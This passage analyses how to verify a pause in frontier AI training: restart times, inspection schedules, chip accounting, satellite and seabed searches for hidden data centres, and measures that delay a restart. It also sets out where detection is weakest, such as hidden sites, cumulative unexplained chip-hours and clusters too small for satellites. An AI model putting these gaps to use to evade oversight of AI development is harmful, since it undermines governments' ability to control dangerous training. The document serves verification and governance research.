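Keeping a large run going is harder. Teague and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 3 training run, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. If interruptions increase in proportion to the number of chips, 100,000 H100s would have one every half hour. A 33-minute reload after each interruption would leave no time for training.

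A team at that scale therefore needs software that can work around a failure without reloading everything, and engineers who know how to use it. After a long pause, an out-of-practice team might have its chips running within days but get little useful work from them for weeks. A trial restart on 1,000 chips would not reveal this problem, because a cluster that small would fail only about once every two days.

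The pauses of 2026 were too short to show how much slower a restart becomes after a year's pause. Until somebody measures this, an assessor should give a range for $P$, perhaps from one week to three months, and check whether the conclusion changes across that range.

### Comparing the total with the time to respond

Suppose the hypothetical developer needs three weeks to restart. Inspectors visit every 30 days and take 5 days to confirm a breach, and other governments then take 14 days to stop the run. These figures are invented. If the developer starts just after a visit, the other governments don't stop it until day 49.

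| Developer's position | Length of run | Restart plus run | Finished by day 49? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s, no checkpoint | 29 days | 50 days | No, one day short |
| Checkpoint 80 per cent complete | 6 days | 27 days | Yes, 22 days early |
| A tenth of the chips | 289 days | 310 days | No |
| After a year of chips doubling every six months | 7 days | 28 days | Yes, 21 days early |

With either the checkpoint or the extra chips, preparation takes much longer than the run. More chips could save only a few more days, so the estimate of $P$ matters most in these cases. Weekly inspections would cut the response time to 26 days, which is just short enough in all four cases.

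The deadline also depends on what other governments want to prevent. After two years of pause, the follower in Gan's main example still needs 5.74 months to overtake the leader. A response within 49 days would easily prevent that, even if it came too late to stop a particular training run.

The arithmetic leaves out several things:

- **Trial runs.** Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, according to Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. A developer with new methods might need weeks of testing before it risked a full run.
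- **Post-training and testing.** These add time after the main run.
- **Losses at scale.** Four times as many chips will usually be somewhat less than four times as fast.
- **Research during the pause.** Scher cites a finding that about half the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100s to develop. A paused developer could probably continue such work unnoticed and return with a method that needs less compute.

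Research during the pause would shorten the total, while the other three would lengthen it. The method also does not estimate how dangerous a $10^{26}$ FLOP model would be.

### Ability and intent

Restart time measures what a developer could do, but not whether it plans to do it. The two call for different evidence:

| | Signs of ability | Signs of intent |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Working chips on networks fast enough for training | Unexplained rentals, or chips withdrawn from customers |
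| Power | Enough supply for the whole stock | A new contract for more than customers need |
| Models | Complete checkpoints and working training code | Unexplained improvements in a model's capabilities |
| Staff | Engineers with experience of large runs | Recruiting such engineers, or recalling them from other work |

Most signs of intent have innocent explanations. A company may rent chips because it has more customers, or recruit engineers to reduce the cost of running its models. Several signs together would be stronger evidence.

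Scher lists 28 ways to check whether researchers are obeying a ban, and several would also help reveal plans to restart. Financial intelligence could detect chip rentals and hiring. High-risk organisations could also be required to submit regular statements, signed by at least five employees from different divisions, that no forbidden research is under way or planned. A company could not easily lie in these statements without involving several people, any of whom might report it. The American financial regulator's whistleblower programme, which Scher suggests as a model, pays 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid over $2 billion since 2010.

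Public statements are weaker evidence. According to Axios, Altman said on a podcast in July 2026, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development". OpenAI restarted its largest planned run on 28 August. The restart was consistent with his remark, since pacing need not mean stopping, so such remarks are of little use in predicting a company's next run.

A developer can change its plans in a day, but it needs months to buy chips or build a data centre. It therefore makes sense to base limits on a developer's ability to restart, and to use signs of intent to decide where to inspect first and how often. Signs of intent may also become harder to find. Interviews and hiring records are useful because frontier research needs skilled people, but Scher expects AI systems to do a large share of that research by the time an agreement takes effect.

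### Checking the declared chips

To confirm that a developer is dormant, outsiders have to check both the chips it declares and the possibility that it has others. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide this into four claims, which would apply to a paused developer as follows:

- **Its reports are accurate.** If it says its chips answered customers' requests with an existing model, inspectors could rerun a sample of the work.
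- **The reported work is allowed.** Running an approved model might be, while training a stronger one is not.
- **Its known data centres did nothing else.** The reported work has to account for all the computing they could have done.
- **It has no hidden data centres or scattered chips.** This requires a search.

A developer that wanted to cheat would lie about whatever inspectors are worst at checking. If inspectors had a 90 per cent chance of catching a false report but only a 40 per cent chance of finding a hidden site, the developer would use a hidden site, and the chance of detection would be about 40 per cent.

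Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, explain how a data centre could account for its computing. It would keep a register of what its chips did, let inspectors verify the entries, and show that the remaining chip-hours were too few for a forbidden training run.

The hypothetical developer has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors could account for 95 per cent of them, the other 3.6 million would be enough for about $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. That is a twentieth of a $10^{26}$ FLOP run but five times the cap in MIRI's draft treaty. If the same amount went unexplained every month, the total would reach $10^{26}$ FLOP in about 19 months, so inspectors would need to carry the unexplained total forward instead of starting again each month.

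Baker and colleagues describe six sources of evidence, which they call layers. In principle, each could support all four checks.

| Layer | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Some exist, but probably not secure enough | Inspectors may have to trust the supplier, and old chips may need replacing |
| Devices that record data passing between chips | Needs research, though engineers could add them to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip |
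| Sensors that measure power and other physical signals | Needs research, though also possible with existing chips | Inspectors need separate, trusted computers for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Ready | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Staff interviews | Mostly ready | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | In use for other purposes | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

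A RAND working paper argues that states could eventually verify limits on large-scale AI with confidence, but that a violator could probably get around the three technical layers until much more research is done. The paper is based on a literature review and 18 expert interviews, not on trials. It concentrates on amounts of computing that would occupy thousands of chips for several months. Finishing the 80 per cent checkpoint would take about that much, since $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP would occupy 5,000 H100s for almost four months. But the hypothetical developer could do it in six days, so inspectors would also have to work quickly.

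Scher and Thiergart likewise found that most technical methods needed years of development, but they argue that physical access can often replace them. Ansari rates on-site inspection as usable now but notes that it needs many people and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

Idle chips are easier to check than busy ones because inspectors do not have to distinguish training from other work. But *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) treats switching chips off as a last resort, since customers would lose the service.

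### Searching for hidden chips

Public information is enough to find many large data centres, but not to show that the list is complete. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to their owners, but identified the buildings for only 15 per cent of the total, partly because it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million chips, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

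A million H100s in one cluster could complete a $10^{26}$ FLOP run in about three days. Many of the missing chips probably belong to small, legitimate owners, so a hidden cluster of that size is unlikely. But a hidden cluster a tenth as large, equal to the hypothetical developer's whole stock, is still consistent with the records.

Satellites can help because large data centres need unusual cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts, and its cooling equipment looks out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

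In one test, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Four sites are too few to set a firm limit. These results also don't account for owners trying to conceal their sites, though Koopmanschap and Barten think 100,000 chips would be hard to hide.

Teague and colleagues examined the possibility of a secret data centre on the seabed, though they consider underground sites and disguised factories more likely. Powering and cooling 100,000 H100s there would be feasible, but the constant repairs that large training runs need would be very difficult under water. Once the site was running, its heat would probably be undetectable except in calm, shallow water. It would be easiest to find during construction, since only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 can lay the power cables it would need.

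Inspectors could find a hidden site during a year of construction, but once the site is complete, it may need only weeks to start training. They therefore need to search throughout a pause, even when there is no sign that anyone intends to restart.

### Why detection may become harder

Barnett identifies several trends that could leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they wanted to, and judges how easily each could be reversed:

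| Trend | Reversibility | Effect on detection |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips spread to more owners and countries | Difficult | More sites to find, with fewer reliable records |
| Training across distant sites improves | Difficult | A violator can use smaller sites |
| Algorithms become more efficient | Almost impossible | A violator needs fewer chips |
| Developers learn to deceive chip monitors | Reversible | Declared sites need more intrusive checks |
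| Someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible | Inspectors must also watch the few chips needed to run it |

More efficient algorithms could quickly make current detection methods inadequate. If efficiency triples each year, the lowest estimate Barnett cites, a violator could match the hypothetical developer's 29-day run with about 33,000 chips after one year and 11,000 after two. Soon afterwards, it would need fewer than 10,000 chips, the level below which satellite detection becomes unreliable. At the highest estimate, a 60-fold yearly gain, it would reach that level in less than seven months.

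Barnett argues that governments should act early because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or can predict how capable a model will be before training it. The argument is convincing about the direction of these trends but doesn't establish when they would become decisive. New chips are also still easy to track because so few factories make them. Barnett therefore recommends keeping that supply chain concentrated, finding existing chips and developing better monitors now. These steps would help even a government that never ordered a halt.

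### Measures that lengthen a restart

The next table ranks measures by a rough judgement of how much time each would add for the hypothetical developer. Some measures slow the restart, while others slow the training run that follows. A measure is reversible if an honest developer could easily undo it when the pause ended.

| Measure | Time added | Reversibility | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismantle AI chips and the factories that make them | A decade or more, by MIRI's estimate | Very low | Extreme |
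| Have chips slow to 1 per cent of normal speed unless regulators renew a licence | Almost 8 years | High | High, and the technology is not ready |
| Take away nine-tenths of the chips | 260 days | Medium, since stored chips age | Very high |
| Remove the fast network between racks | The time to reinstall it, or up to about 260 days without it | High | Moderate |
| Move training staff to other work | Unknown, perhaps months | Medium | High for the staff and the company |
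| Delete a checkpoint that is 80 per cent complete | 23 days | None | Low |
| Forbid new chips | 22 days after one year of pause, 27 after two | High | Moderate, and rising |
| Switch off all chips | Days to weeks | High | High, because customers lose the service |

Licensed chips look best in the table, but Ansari finds that they still need research and would take years to replace existing chips. Countries may also refuse chips that a foreign authority could disable. Deleting a checkpoint is easy but offers little assurance, because outsiders cannot confirm that no copy remains. Switching off chips adds little time to a restart but makes it much easier to notice.

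As a stopgap, the AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to use all their chips to serve customers. This would cost far less than switching the chips off, but it would delay a restart only by the time needed to move them back to training.

Removing the fast network, as in Plan A, offers the best balance among the measures that might be available soon, since customers keep their service and a restart would be hard to hide. Scher and Thiergart describe a version in which groups of 128 chips keep fast connections to one another but can send very little data outside the group. They think it would need only minor changes to existing technology. Ansari is more doubtful, because distributed training is improving quickly and nobody has worked out what speed limit would stop frontier training without harming legitimate work.

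Suppose reinstalling the network took 60 days while the developer completed its other preparations. Restarting and finishing the training run would then take 89 days, well over the 49 days that inspectors and governments needed. If the developer's chips doubled every six months for two years, the run itself would take less than two days, but the total would still be about 62. Forbidding new chips would therefore add less than a month at declared sites. The ban would matter more at hidden sites, where nobody would have removed the network and a violator might be limited only by the number of chips and people it could obtain.
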